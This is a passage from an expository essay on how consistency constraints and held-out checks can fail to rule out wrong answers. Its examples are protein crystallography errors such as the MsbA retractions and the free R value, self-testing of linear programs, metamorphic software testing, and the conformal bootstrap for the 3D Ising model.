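| Sequence network with alignment, 32 bits | 2 | 2 | 5 | 5 |
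| Sequence network with alignment, 64 bits | 3 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

He and Yuan conclude that neither remedy replaces the other. By their own standard, 64-bit precision rescued only one run in five on each equation. With the looser limit, it rescued nearly all of them, so most of those networks had found the right solution but fitted it imprecisely. This supports Xu and colleagues more than the one-in-five results suggest. On convection, the sequence network succeeded only with the alignment term, a constraint that doesn't require correct answers. Even with that term, it failed in two or three runs out of five. Five runs per setting are too few to rank the methods closely.

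These tests all use equations whose solutions are known, so the researchers can tell when a network has failed. The remedies either add conditions that exclude particular false solutions or help training get past them. A measurement excludes them more directly. In the example y′ = y − y³, a single reading of 0.97 at t = 6 would raise the squared error of the constant solution from 0.0001 to about 0.94.

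## Protein structures that met their restraints and were wrong

Skilled protein crystallographers with good software have published structures that were wrong almost everywhere. They had thousands of measurements, although a single measurement can rule out a false solution to an equation. Their models had nearly perfect chemistry and seemed to fit the data, but the atoms were in the wrong places.

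### How crystallographers fit a structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. To find the shape, crystallographers grow a crystal of the protein and send X-rays through it. The crystal scatters the X-rays into many separate beams, called *reflections*, and a detector measures the brightness of each. The brightness gives the amplitude of the beam's wave but not its *phase*, which is the position of its crests. Crystallographers need both to compute a map of the crystal's electrons, which shows where the atoms are. They therefore get the phases another way, for example by adding heavy atoms to the crystal or by starting from a similar protein whose structure they already know.

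Someone then traces the chain through the map. Refinement software moves the atoms so that the amplitudes computed from the model, F_c, come closer to the measured ones, F_o. It also penalises bond lengths and angles that differ from standard values. These *restraints* are soft constraints, like the equation in the loss of a physics-informed network. The *R factor* measures how much disagreement with the data remains:

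R = Σ | |F_o| − k|F_c| | / Σ |F_o|

The sums run over the reflections, and k puts the two sets of amplitudes on the same scale. If three measured amplitudes are 100, 60 and 40 and the model gives 90, 70 and 30, R is 30/200, or 15%. A model whose amplitudes were unrelated to the measured ones would have an R of about 59%.

How well the data determine the structure depends on their *resolution*, the size of the smallest detail they contain. Crystallographers measure it in ångströms (Å), or ten-billionths of a metre, and smaller values mean finer detail. The number of reflections is inversely proportional to the cube of this value. The table gives rough counts for a crystal that is half water, which is typical.

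| Resolution | Measurements per atom | Measurements per coordinate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 Å | 9 | 3 |
| 3 Å | 2.7 | 0.9 |
| 4.5 Å | 0.8 | 0.3 |

Each atom has three coordinates, and the software often fits a fourth number, the *B factor*, which describes how far the atom strays from its average position. At 3 Å or worse, the measurements are too few to fix all these numbers, and the set of solutions that fit them is far too large to list, unlike the sets for the digits and traffic rules. The restraints and the crystallographer's judgement have to supply the rest. In *Validation of protein crystal structures*, Kleywegt (2006) estimates that a model from high-resolution data is probably more than 95% determined by those data. He writes that at resolutions worse than about 2 Å, some published models seem to owe more to the crystallographer's imagination than to the data.

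### A chain traced backwards

In *Where freedom is given, liberties are taken* (1995), Gerard Kleywegt and T. Alwyn Jones tested how good a wrong model could look. They deliberately traced a protein chain backwards through the electron density map and then refined the model. They judged it by the statistics crystallographers normally reported: the R factor, the deviations of bonds and angles from their standard values, the average B factor and the estimated error in the atoms' positions. Kleywegt recounts that the backwards model looked better by these criteria than a carefully refined correct one.

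The bond lengths and angles could not have exposed the mistake, because the software had adjusted the atoms to make them right, and a chain can have standard bonds whichever way it runs. The R factor is little better as a check when the model has many adjustable numbers. Kleywegt explains that a crystallographer can always lower it, even for a backwards chain, by discarding measurements that disagree with the model, or by giving the model more freedom with extra water molecules or looser restraints. For years, crystallographers had generally taken an R factor below 25% as a sign that a model was essentially correct. In the conference abstract *Au or FeS2?*, Kleywegt and Jones (1996) called a low R factor and good geometry "necessary, but hopelessly insufficient".

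### The free R value

Axel Brünger had introduced a better test in 1992, the *free R value*. Before refinement, the crystallographer sets aside a small share of the reflections, which the software never fits. The free R value is the R factor computed on these held-out reflections alone.

The test works because every atom contributes to every reflection. If the atoms are in the right places, the model also predicts reflections that were not used to fit it. Refinement can lower a wrong model's ordinary R factor by adjusting excess degrees of freedom to match the fitted reflections, but this does little to improve the model's fit to the others. Kleywegt reports that researchers refined several deliberately mistraced models to deceptively low R factors, whereas the free R value proved much more reliable and harder to manipulate. Brünger suggested caution about any model with a free R value above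 40%.

The gap between the two values is also informative, since a large one suggests that the model fits noise. *Errors in structural biology are not the exception*, a study of over-refinement, uses a formula for the ratio that refinement should reach if only random errors remain:

free R / R = √[(1 + aN/f) / (1 − aN/f)]

Here N is the number of atoms, f is the number of reflections, and a is the number of independent quantities fitted per atom, which is smaller when the restraints are strong. With ten reflections per atom and a = 2, the ratio is √(1.2/0.8), or about 1.22, so an R factor of 20% should go with a free R value of about 24%. *Errors in structural biology are not the exception* plotted the ratios for all entries with a resolution better than 4 Å in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures, and showed that some models were over-refined and others under-refined.

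### The MsbA retractions

MsbA is a transporter, a protein that moves molecules across a bacterium's membrane. Researchers study its family partly because some members pump drugs out of cells. Geoffrey Chang and Christopher Roth published a structure of MsbA in *Science* in 2001, at a resolution of 4.5 Å. By 2005, Chang's group had published four more papers on MsbA and EmrE, an unrelated transporter. *Retraction* (Chang, Roth and colleagues, 2006) withdrew the three papers in *Science*, and the other two retractions followed in 2007. Other papers had cited these five papers 729 times, according to *Retractions unsettle structural bio* (Gawrylewski).

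The measured amplitudes fit a structure and its mirror image almost equally well. Heavy atoms create small differences in brightness between otherwise equally bright pairs of reflections, and the sign of those differences distinguishes the structure from its mirror image. A program written in Chang's laboratory swapped the two members of each pair, which reversed every sign.

Jeffrey (2009), in *Analysis of errors in the structure determination of MsbA*, reproduced the mistake on two other proteins by reversing the signs in their data. The software that locates the heavy atoms always finds two mirror-image arrangements, and with correct data only the right one leads to a readable map. Reversing the signs makes the wrong arrangement lead to a readable map instead, which is the mirror image of the true one. The quality scores barely changed. One correlation score was 73.5% with correct data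 and 73.6% with reversed data for a protein at 1.8 Å, and 64.8% and 64.3% for one at 3.8 Å. The reversed data and the mirrored arrangement were also consistent with each other, so checking one against the other showed the heavy atoms exactly where the wrong solution had put them.

Amino acids in proteins have a fixed handedness, and so do the helices they form. This makes a mirrored map recognizable if its resolution is high enough. At 1.8 Å, it shows amino acids of the wrong hand. At 3.8 Å, Jeffrey could still see which way the helices turned, but at 4.5 Å this became very difficult. Chang and his colleagues built ordinary amino acids into the mirrored map, fitting each helix into a blurred cylinder of density. They also connected the helices incorrectly where the density between them was broken.

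When Ma and Chang retracted an EmrE structure, they described it as having the wrong hand. Gawrylewski called the published MsbA structure essentially a mirror image of the correct one, but it had other errors too. When Jeffrey mirrored the published model and laid it over the corrected structure, many helices were in similar places but the chains did not match.

### What the statistics showed

The first MsbA model had an R factor of 38% and a free R value of 45%. The free R value was above Brünger's threshold and at the top of the range for archived structures at similar resolution, which in December 2007 ran from 22% to 45% and averaged 33%. Chang and Roth attributed the poor fit to disorder in the crystal. They replaced the single model with 16 copies that could move apart, and the free R value fell to 38%.

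The R factor fell further, to 27%, so the gap grew from 7 points to 11. By the rough count above, 16 copies at 4.5 Å leave about one measurement for every 60 coordinates, although restraints that kept the molecules within each copy similar limited how freely the atoms could move. Jeffrey argues that the fit improved because extra copies let the atoms move away from a wrong model. The same technique lowered the free R value from 41% to 33% for MsbA from another bacterium, *Vibrio cholerae*. In both cases, the technique moved a model from above the threshold to below it.

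Two other choices probably made the free R values look better. The first MsbA crystal contained eight nearly identical molecules in its repeating unit, so some reflections were closely related. Chang's group chose the held-out reflections at random, so the fitted data contained information about them. Holding out whole bands of resolution reduces this overlap in information. For three of the five structures, the group also left out the weakest measurements. Applying the same cutoff to the corrected structure of the first MsbA protein would discard about a third of the possible reflections and lower its free R value from 31% to 28%.

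The table compares four wrong models with their corrected versions. The bond error is the typical deviation from standard bond lengths.

| Structure | Free R: wrong, corrected | Gap between free R and R: wrong, corrected | Bond error: wrong, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| MsbA, *E. coli* | 38%, 31% | 11, 3 points | 0.009, 0.008 Å |
| MsbA, *Salmonella* | 33%, 36% | 5, 2 points | 0.006, 0.012 Å |
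| EmrE with a bound substrate | 35%, 36% | 7, 3 points | 0.030, 0.013 Å |
| EmrE alone | 35%, 36% | 3, 2 points | 0.010, 0.013 Å |

The wrong model had the better free R value in three of the four pairs and the better bond lengths in two. Only the gap between the R value and the free R value was larger for the wrong model in every pair, and only in the EmrE pair was the difference as small as one point. Most of the pairs have different resolutions, so the comparison is imperfect, but the published free R values alone would not have identified the wrong structures. Jeffrey thinks the group cared more about getting the free R value into a publishable range than about checking how well the model fitted the map. A held-out score is much less useful when researchers change their methods until it looks acceptable.

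### How other evidence exposed the error

The structures in the five papers did not meet Lewis's condition that witnesses be independent, though the papers seemed to support one another. Each structure had its own experimental data, but the group processed the data with the same faulty program. Jeffrey also finds that the group's earlier models influenced how it read later maps.

Some researchers were suspicious from the start because biochemical experiments on related proteins suggested a different arrangement. Christopher Higgins, who studied this family of transporters, told Gawrylewski that his group "knew it was wrong, but couldn't prove why". Nobody had another structure of a complete transporter of this kind for comparison until September 2006, when Roger Dawson and Kasper Locher published a much sharper structure of a related bacterial transporter in *Nature*. It was incompatible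 with the MsbA models. *When biochemistry meets structural biology* (2007) treats the EmrE structures as a warning against ignoring biochemical results.

### Routine validation and the limits of geometry

Structures in the archive now come with a standard validation report. *Exploration of questionable backbone conformations in crystallographic structure models* lists the report's main measures as resolution, the free R value, a count of atoms that sit too close together, and a score for how well each amino acid fits its part of the map. The last measure covers the check that Jeffrey says the MsbA work neglected. Automated projects also recompute published scores from the deposited measurements. *PDB_REDO* found that the recomputed R factors and free R values were usually slightly higher than the reported ones, partly because it used all the measurements. It also warns that the recomputed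 free R value is too low if the depositors included the held-out reflections in their last rounds of refinement.

These checks depend on what the researchers deposit. For a corrected EmrE structure, RCSB PDB, the archive's American site, lists a free R value of 36.4% from the depositors and 47.8% from a program called DCC. The difference may arise because Chang's group deposited only one atom per amino acid for the corrected models, so no one can reproduce the original fit. According to the wwPDB report on another entry, 1CBI, two of the programs did not run, so the report's section on the data is incomplete.

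More geometric checks might have exposed the backwards chain, if the software had not already used them in refinement. Kleywegt recommends the Ramachandran plot, which shows pairs of twist angles along the chain. Many combinations of these angles would make atoms collide, and refinement does not usually restrain the angles, so a badly traced chain tends to have many unusual pairs. A charged amino acid buried in an oily pocket is another sign of error. But if trainers or crystallographers add such a check to the fitting, the software can satisfy it, and the check is no longer independent.

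For MsbA, geometry was much weaker evidence. The wrong *Salmonella* model had 73% of its amino acids in the most favoured region of the plot of twist angles, and the two wrong EmrE models had 82% and 76%. Jeffrey could not compare these with the corrected models, which lacked the necessary atoms. He also tried a stronger constraint, that one part of MsbA should resemble the same part of HisP, a related protein with a known structure. For *E. coli* MsbA, the corrected model matched HisP at 90 positions and the wrong one at only 44. For *Salmonella* MsbA, the wrong model did better, matching 195 positions with an average distance of 1.3 Å, compared with 176 positions at 1.5 Å for the corrected one. Chang's group knew of the similarity before building the models, which may have biased the test.

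Held-out reflections alone could not have ruled out a perfect mirror image of the protein, made of amino acids of the wrong hand, because it would predict the held-out amplitudes as well as the true structure does. Only the known handedness of amino acids excludes it. The first MsbA model had a high free R value because it combined amino acids of the correct hand with a map of the opposite hand, and no arrangement of atoms could satisfy both in detail.

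Jeffrey also notes that none of the five structures had selenium data. Researchers can grow a protein with selenium in place of the sulphur in one amino acid, methionine, and then locate the selenium atoms in the crystal. Each atom marks a known place in the sequence, so it anchors the trace of the chain. The reversed signs would have mirrored the selenium positions too, but a chain with its helices connected in the wrong order would still have put many of its methionines in the wrong places.

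## Self-testing programs and the Ising model: relations that nearly fix the answer

In some problems, the constraints leave so few solutions that one or two outside facts can identify the right one. The best-understood case is in software testing, where there is a proof of how close a program that passes its checks must be to a consistent answer.

### Checking a program against itself

Programmers can test a program by comparing it with another program for the same task. Warmbrand (2003), in *A Guide to Self-Testing/Correcting Pairs*, warns that a common mistake in one program is likely to appear in the other too, so the comparison may miss it. Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld (1993), in *Self-testing/correcting with applications to numerical problems*, instead compared one program's answers with each other.

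Suppose a program f should multiply by 5 modulo 101, where the numbers run from 0 to 100 and then wrap around, so 100 + 1 = 0. If f is correct, then f(x + y) = f(x) + f(y) for every x and y. The *linearity test* draws x and y at random, runs f on x, y and x + y, and checks this equation. The tester doesn't need to know any correct answers.

With 101 inputs and 101 possible answers to each, there are 101¹⁰¹ functions, or about 3 × 10²⁰². A function that passes for every pair must have f(2) = f(1) + f(1), f(3) = f(2) + f(1) and so on, so f(x) is always x times f(1). Since f(1) can take 101 values, only 101 functions pass, called the *linear* functions. One of them multiplies by 5, and the other 100 are wrong, including the one that always answers 0. Checking that f(1) = 5 rules out all 100 wrong functions.

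### A guarantee for every fixed program

That count covers functions that pass all 10,201 checks. Real programs may take inputs with hundreds of digits, so a tester can try only a random sample. A program may also pass most checks but not all. Blum and colleagues proved that a program that nearly always passes must be close to a linear function. *Lecture Notes on Linearity (Group Homomorphism) Testing* (Goldreich, 2016) proves that if a random check fails with probability ρ < 1/6, then some linear function agrees with the program on at least a fraction 1 − 2ρ of inputs. A program that fails 1% of checks therefore agrees with a linear function on at least 98% of inputs.

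The proof constructs the linear function from the program's own answers.

1. Each input y gives a "vote" on the answer at x, which is f(x + y) − f(y). If f is linear, every vote equals f(x). Let φ(x) be the most common vote.
2. φ agrees with f on at least 1 − 2ρ of inputs. Wherever they differ, at least half of the votes disagree with f(x), and each of those votes is a failed check. If this happened on more than 2ρ of inputs, more than ρ of all checks would fail.
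3. At every x, φ(x) has at least 1 − 2ρ of the votes. Draw two random voters, y₁ and y₂. The equations f(y₁) + f(y₂ − y₁) = f(y₂) and f(x + y₁) + f(y₂ − y₁) = f(x + y₂) are each a random check, so both hold with probability at least 1 − 2ρ. Subtracting one from the other shows that the two votes are equal. Two random votes can agree this often only if the most common vote has at least that share.
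4. φ is linear. For any x and y, draw a random r and look at three votes: f(x + r) − f(r) for φ(x), f(r) − f(r − y) for φ(y), and f(x + r) − f(r − y) for φ(x + y). Each is wrong with probability at most 2ρ, which is less than 1/3, so at least one r makes all three right. For that r, the votes for φ(x) and φ(y) add up to the vote for φ(x + y).

The argument requires only that the program's answer to each input stay the same during the test. Even a program designed to pass the test while giving wrong answers would have to be close to a linear function. But a program that remembered earlier questions could pass every check by answering x and y at random and then returning the sum of those answers for x + y.

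The checks must also cover all the inputs. The physics networks could violate their equation between the points where their trainers checked it, but here every input is equally likely to appear in a check.

A few errors cause many failed checks because each check uses three inputs. Goldreich shows that if the program differs from the nearest linear function on a share δ of inputs, at least 3δ − 6δ² of checks fail. A program that multiplies by 5 modulo 101 but gets ten inputs wrong fails at least about 24% of checks, so it has less than a 0.5% chance of passing 20 in a row.

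The guarantee disappears when more checks fail. Consider a function that takes inputs modulo 9 and gives answers modulo 3 by dividing by 3 and rounding to the nearest whole number:

| Input | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |

The function passes 63 of the 81 possible checks, or 78%. The only linear functions here are 0, x and 2x modulo 3, and it agrees with each of them on three of the nine inputs. Goldreich reports that any function that differs from every linear function on at least a quarter of its inputs fails at least 2/9 of checks, and this one fails exactly 2/9. For much lower pass rates, *Derandomized Non-Abelian Homomorphism Testing in Low Soundness Regime* (2024) cites a result by Samorodnitsky in which the agreement with a linear function is exponentially small. So a high pass rate is informative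 here, but a moderate one may be only weak evidence that a function is close to linear.

### Repairing the answers and choosing the multiplier

The votes in the proof can also correct a program's errors. To find the answer at x, a *self-corrector* picks a random r, computes f(x + r) − f(r), repeats this with new values of r and returns the most common result. *A Theory for Probabilistic Polynomial-Time Reasoning* (2026) describes this step as the key idea behind linearity testing. Each vote uses two answers, so if the program is wrong on one input in five, a vote is wrong at most two times in five, and enough votes almost always give the right result. This works even if the program always gets x wrong.

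Language models trained on majority votes lack this protection, because all their votes are answers to the same question. A self-corrector's votes at x come from other, randomly chosen inputs, and the program can't get most of those wrong if it is wrong on only a fifth of all inputs.

The self-corrector finds the nearest linear function, which may have the wrong multiplier. Checking that f(1) = 5 rules this out if the program is perfectly linear, but not if it is only nearly linear. For example, a program could multiply by 7 modulo 101 but return 5 when the input is 1. It would pass this check and about 97% of linearity checks, but it would be wrong on 99 of the 101 inputs.

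Blum and colleagues therefore used a *neighbor test*, which Warmbrand describes. The tester picks a random z and checks that f(z + 1) = f(z) + 5. The program above passes only when z is 0, so it fails on 100 of the 101 values of z. The number 5 is still the only outside information, but the tester now uses it across the whole range of inputs.

Warmbrand gives a tester of this kind for multiplication modulo any number. It almost always passes programs wrong on at most 1 in 864 inputs and almost always rejects those wrong on at least 1 in 16. For 99% confidence, it needs about 6,900 linearity checks and 192 neighbor checks, regardless of the size of the numbers. It allows fewer than 1% of the linearity checks to fail, but it can allow up to a quarter of the neighbor checks to fail because a nearly linear program with the wrong multiplier fails almost all of them.

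Testing ordinary multiplication of whole numbers doesn't require the neighbor test. The tester fixes y and splits x into two random parts, x₁ and x₂, that add up to x modulo 2ⁿ. When the actual sum of the parts is x + 2ⁿ, the correct products f(x) = xy satisfy f(x₁) + f(x₂) = f(x) + y·2ⁿ. A program that returned twice the right product would pass when the parts add up to exactly x, but fail when they add up to x + 2ⁿ, because the last term would have to be 2y·2ⁿ. The known number y in the rule therefore breaks the symmetry between the linear functions.

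These methods work only for certain kinds of functions, according to MIT's *Testing & Correcting Linear Functions*. The self-corrector must be able to calculate the answer at any input from the answers at random inputs. Warmbrand lists integer and modular multiplication, modular exponentiation, and multiplication of matrices and polynomials over finite fields among the functions that allow this.

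### Testing software with a handful of relations

Most programs don't have such a property, but their answers still obey relations. *Metamorphic testing* uses these relations when nobody can say what the correct output is. In an example from Segura, Sánchez and colleagues, a tester checks that a sine program gives the same value for sin(12) and sin(π − 12), without knowing what that value should be. The shortest route between two places on a map of two-way roads must also be the same length in both directions.

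*How Effectively does Metamorphic Testing Alleviate the Oracle Problem?* (Liu, Kuo and colleagues, 2014) measured how close such relations come to a full answer key. The researchers took five Java programs and generated thousands of faulty versions, each with one small automatic change, such as a different arithmetic operator. University students with three hours of training in the method then had 90 minutes per program to write relations.

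For comparison, the researchers also tested the same versions by counting a fault only if the program crashed, and by comparing every answer with the correct program's answer. If crashes revealed 300 faulty versions and comparison with the correct answers revealed 700, then relations that revealed 660 would close 90% of the gap.

| Program | Faulty versions | Relations found | Relations needed to close 90% of the gap, on average | Gap closed by all relations |
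|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbors of a point | 698 | 16 | 5 | 96% |
| Simplifying a finite automaton | 1,660 | 16 | 4 | 103% |
| Packing several knapsacks | 1,905 | 27 | 4 | 102% |
| Multiplying sparse matrices | 212 | 22 | 3 | 118% |
| Covering a set with few subsets | 258 | 18 | 6 | 100% |

Some values exceed 100% because the relations create new test inputs, which sometimes reveal faults that the answer key's inputs missed. The relations also exposed three real faults in the published programs, two in the knapsack program and one in the matrix program. Liu and colleagues corrected these before making the faulty versions.

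Liu and colleagues conclude that three to six *diverse* relations are enough, but the averages in the table come from arbitrary sets of relations. They tested diversity separately by asking four experienced assessors to group similar relations. Relations from different groups found more faults overall than randomly chosen ones, although the difference was not significant for the nearest-neighbor and knapsack programs.

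The relations worked well partly because the faulty programs were nearly correct. Liu and colleagues assume programmers make small mistakes, and a small random change is unlikely to preserve several different relations at once. In constraint-only training, however, the optimizer searches for whatever satisfies the relations. For example, a program that returns twice the product of two matrices still satisfies A(B + C) = AB + AC and the rule for transposing a product. It fails only when a tester multiplies a matrix by the identity, where the right answer is known.

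Liu and colleagues explain their result by noting that two different polynomials of degree at most n agree on at most n inputs, so comparing their values at a few random inputs will almost certainly tell them apart. But those values are correct answers, so the argument explains why a few labels would be enough and does not show that relations alone would be.

It is also hard to tell in advance whether a set of relations is strong enough. *Metamorphic Coverage* (2025) examined ten metamorphic testing methods and found that researchers most often judge them by the number of bugs found, which they can count only after testing. The paper proposes comparing which parts of the code run on the related inputs. If both inputs run the same code, a fault there may affect both outputs in the same way, so the relation would still hold.

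### Deriving numbers from consistency conditions

Physicists have used constraints to calculate numbers they could not derive exactly. The *Ising model* is a grid of tiny magnets, called spins, that point up or down and tend to line up with their neighbors. At one temperature, called the critical point, the model changes from an ordered state to a disordered one. At this point, the correlation between two spins a distance r apart falls in proportion to r^(−2Δσ), where Δσ is the *scaling dimension* of the spin. Another scaling dimension, Δε, describes the energy of neighboring spins. The same numbers describe the critical points of many liquids and some magnets.

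Lars Onsager and Bruria Kaufman solved the two-dimensional model exactly in the 1940s, but nobody has solved the three-dimensional one. By 2012, simulations and approximations had put Δσ at 0.5182 and Δε at 1.413, with uncertainties of 0.0003 and 0.001. At that value of Δσ, doubling the distance between two spins roughly halves their correlation.

In *Solving the 3D Ising Model with the Conformal Bootstrap*, El-Showk, Paulos and colleagues (2012) instead assumed that the critical point has *conformal symmetry*, meaning that its laws stay the same under rotations, changes of scale and other transformations that preserve angles. With this symmetry, physicists can replace a pair of nearby quantities with a sum of single ones, called *operators*, each with its own scaling dimension.

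Consider the correlation of four spins at points 1, 2, 3 and 4. One can combine 1 with 2 and 3 with 4, or 1 with 4 and 2 with 3. Both calculations describe the same correlation, so they must give the same result. This condition is called *crossing symmetry*. Writing s for Δσ, it says:

vˢ · g(u, v) = uˢ · g(v, u), where g(u, v) = 1 + p₁G₁(u, v) + p₂G₂(u, v) + …

u and v are ratios formed from the distances between the points. The symmetry determines each function G from the dimension and spin (the number of directions an operator carries) of one operator. The p's are the unknown strengths of the operators' contributions. The equation must hold for every u and v, so the same list of unknowns must satisfy infinitely many conditions.

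The Ising model also satisfies *unitarity*, which requires every p to be the square of a real number, so no p can be negative. Unitarity also sets a minimum for each scaling dimension, which is 0.5 for Δσ. The ban on negative numbers rules out a great deal. For example, the equations p₁ − p₂ = 1 and p₁ + 2p₂ = 0 have only one solution, p₁ = 2/3 and p₂ = −1/3, which is ruled out because p₂ is negative.

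El-Showk and colleagues turned crossing symmetry into a finite set of linear equations by expanding it around one symmetrical arrangement of the four points. For each pair of Δσ and Δε, a computer checked whether any non-negative p's could satisfy the equations. If none could, no theory with those dimensions exists. This conclusion is rigorous even with finitely many equations, because adding more can only rule out more pairs.

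### From a kink to an island

The remaining pairs formed a broad region. Its upper edge began at the *free theory*, in which nothing interacts (Δσ = 0.5 and Δε = 1), and rose, with a sharp kink very close to the known Ising values. The calculation ruled out about half of the small rectangle that earlier estimates had allowed. El-Showk and colleagues could not explain why the Ising model lies so close to the edge.

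Consistency alone could not select the Ising model from this region. For example, the region contains a line of *gaussian* solutions, which satisfy crossing symmetry and unitarity exactly but describe a different system. In these solutions, the correlation of four spins is a sum of products of pair correlations, and Δε = 2Δσ. With Δσ at 0.518, this gives a Δε of 1.036, while the Ising value is 1.413.

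El-Showk and colleagues then added a fact from experiments. An operator is *relevant* if its scaling dimension is below 3, the number of dimensions of space, and experimenters must tune one quantity for each relevant operator to reach the critical point. Each Ising operator is either *even* (unchanged when every spin is flipped) or *odd* (its sign reverses). Experimenters who preserve spin-flip symmetry reach the critical point by tuning only the temperature, so ε must be the only relevant even operator. El-Showk and colleagues therefore required the next even operator to have a dimension of at least 3, which removed part of the region but nothing close to the Ising values.

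Stronger assumptions narrowed the region further. When El-Showk and colleagues required the next even operator to have a dimension of at least 3.8, the region split into two branches, one of which seemed to end at the Ising values. They could raise this minimum only to about 3.84 before it contradicted the earlier estimates of Δσ and Δε. When they added a similar assumption about operators of spin 2, only very small closed regions remained. But these assumptions went beyond what the experiments on tuning had established, and they relied on other estimates of the Ising model.

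*Solving the 3d Ising Model with the Conformal Bootstrap II* (2014) instead picked out the Ising model by conjecturing that it has the smallest *central charge* of all the consistent theories. The central charge roughly measures how many degrees of freedom a theory has. This gave values of Δσ and Δε two to three times more precise than the best simulations at the time, but that precision depended on the conjecture being true. The paper also found numerical evidence that the Ising solution contains fewer operators than a typical solution, which may explain why it is special.

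From 2014, physicists applied crossing symmetry to several correlation functions together, including ones that mix σ and ε. The correlation of four spins involves only even operators, because the product of two odd σ's is even, so a rule about odd operators has no effect there. Combining σ with ε gives odd operators, which let physicists also require σ to be the only relevant odd operator.

This requirement excludes the gaussian solutions. In a gaussian theory, the cube of σ is an odd operator with dimension 3Δσ, or about 1.55, so it is a second relevant odd operator. The fourth power of σ has dimension 4Δσ, or about 2.07, and is a second relevant even one. These operators are absent from the correlation of four spins but appear when the correlations of ε are included. The free theory is excluded for the same reason.

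With these assumptions, the allowed region around the Ising values shrank to a small closed island, as the title of *Precision Islands in the Ising and O(N) Models* (2016) indicates. The related O(N) models, in which each spin is an array with N components, are also consistent theories with their own dimensions and symmetries, as are the free and gaussian theories. The assumptions about symmetry and relevant operators distinguish the Ising model from these theories.

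The calculation also assumes that the Ising model is one of the theories that obey these rules. *100 Years of the (Critical) Ising Model on the Hypercubic Lattice* (2022) notes that even exact values from this method would not prove that the grid of spins has conformal symmetry at its critical point. The evidence for the symmetry is that the values agree with simulations and other approximations, most of which do not use the symmetry and so can provide an independent check.

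### Constraints that tie every answer to the others

The linearity test and the conformal bootstrap both use constraints that link each answer to all the rest. Modulo 101, every answer other than f(0) takes part in 300 of the 10,201 linearity checks. If a program that multiplies by 5 changes its answer at one non-zero input, it must also change its answers at the other 99 to be perfectly consistent again, because two different multipliers, such as 5 and 7, give the same answer only at 0.

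A forecaster trained on the negation rule can change its forecast for one event and stay consistent by adjusting only the forecast for that event's negation. Its errors can therefore be scattered among correct answers, and each new question needs its own anchor. By contrast, a linear function that is correct at one non-zero input is correct at every input, so one anchor is enough.

In the bootstrap, each operator's strength appears in the equations for every arrangement of the four points, and the same strength can appear in several correlation functions. El-Showk and colleagues remark that once some dimensions are known, the others are no longer arbitrary. On its own, this link is a weaker constraint than linearity, because the gaussian solutions form a continuous line, and two consistent theories can be arbitrarily close together until the assumption about relevant operators excludes those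 solutions.

Both cases also depend on a relation that people know, or have strong reason to believe, holds exactly for the right answer. Multiplication is linear by definition, and independent calculations support conformal symmetry. Correct forecasts also satisfy the axioms of probability, but the axioms do not determine most joint probabilities. No known law gives the probability that a government will fall from the probabilities of other, randomly chosen events.
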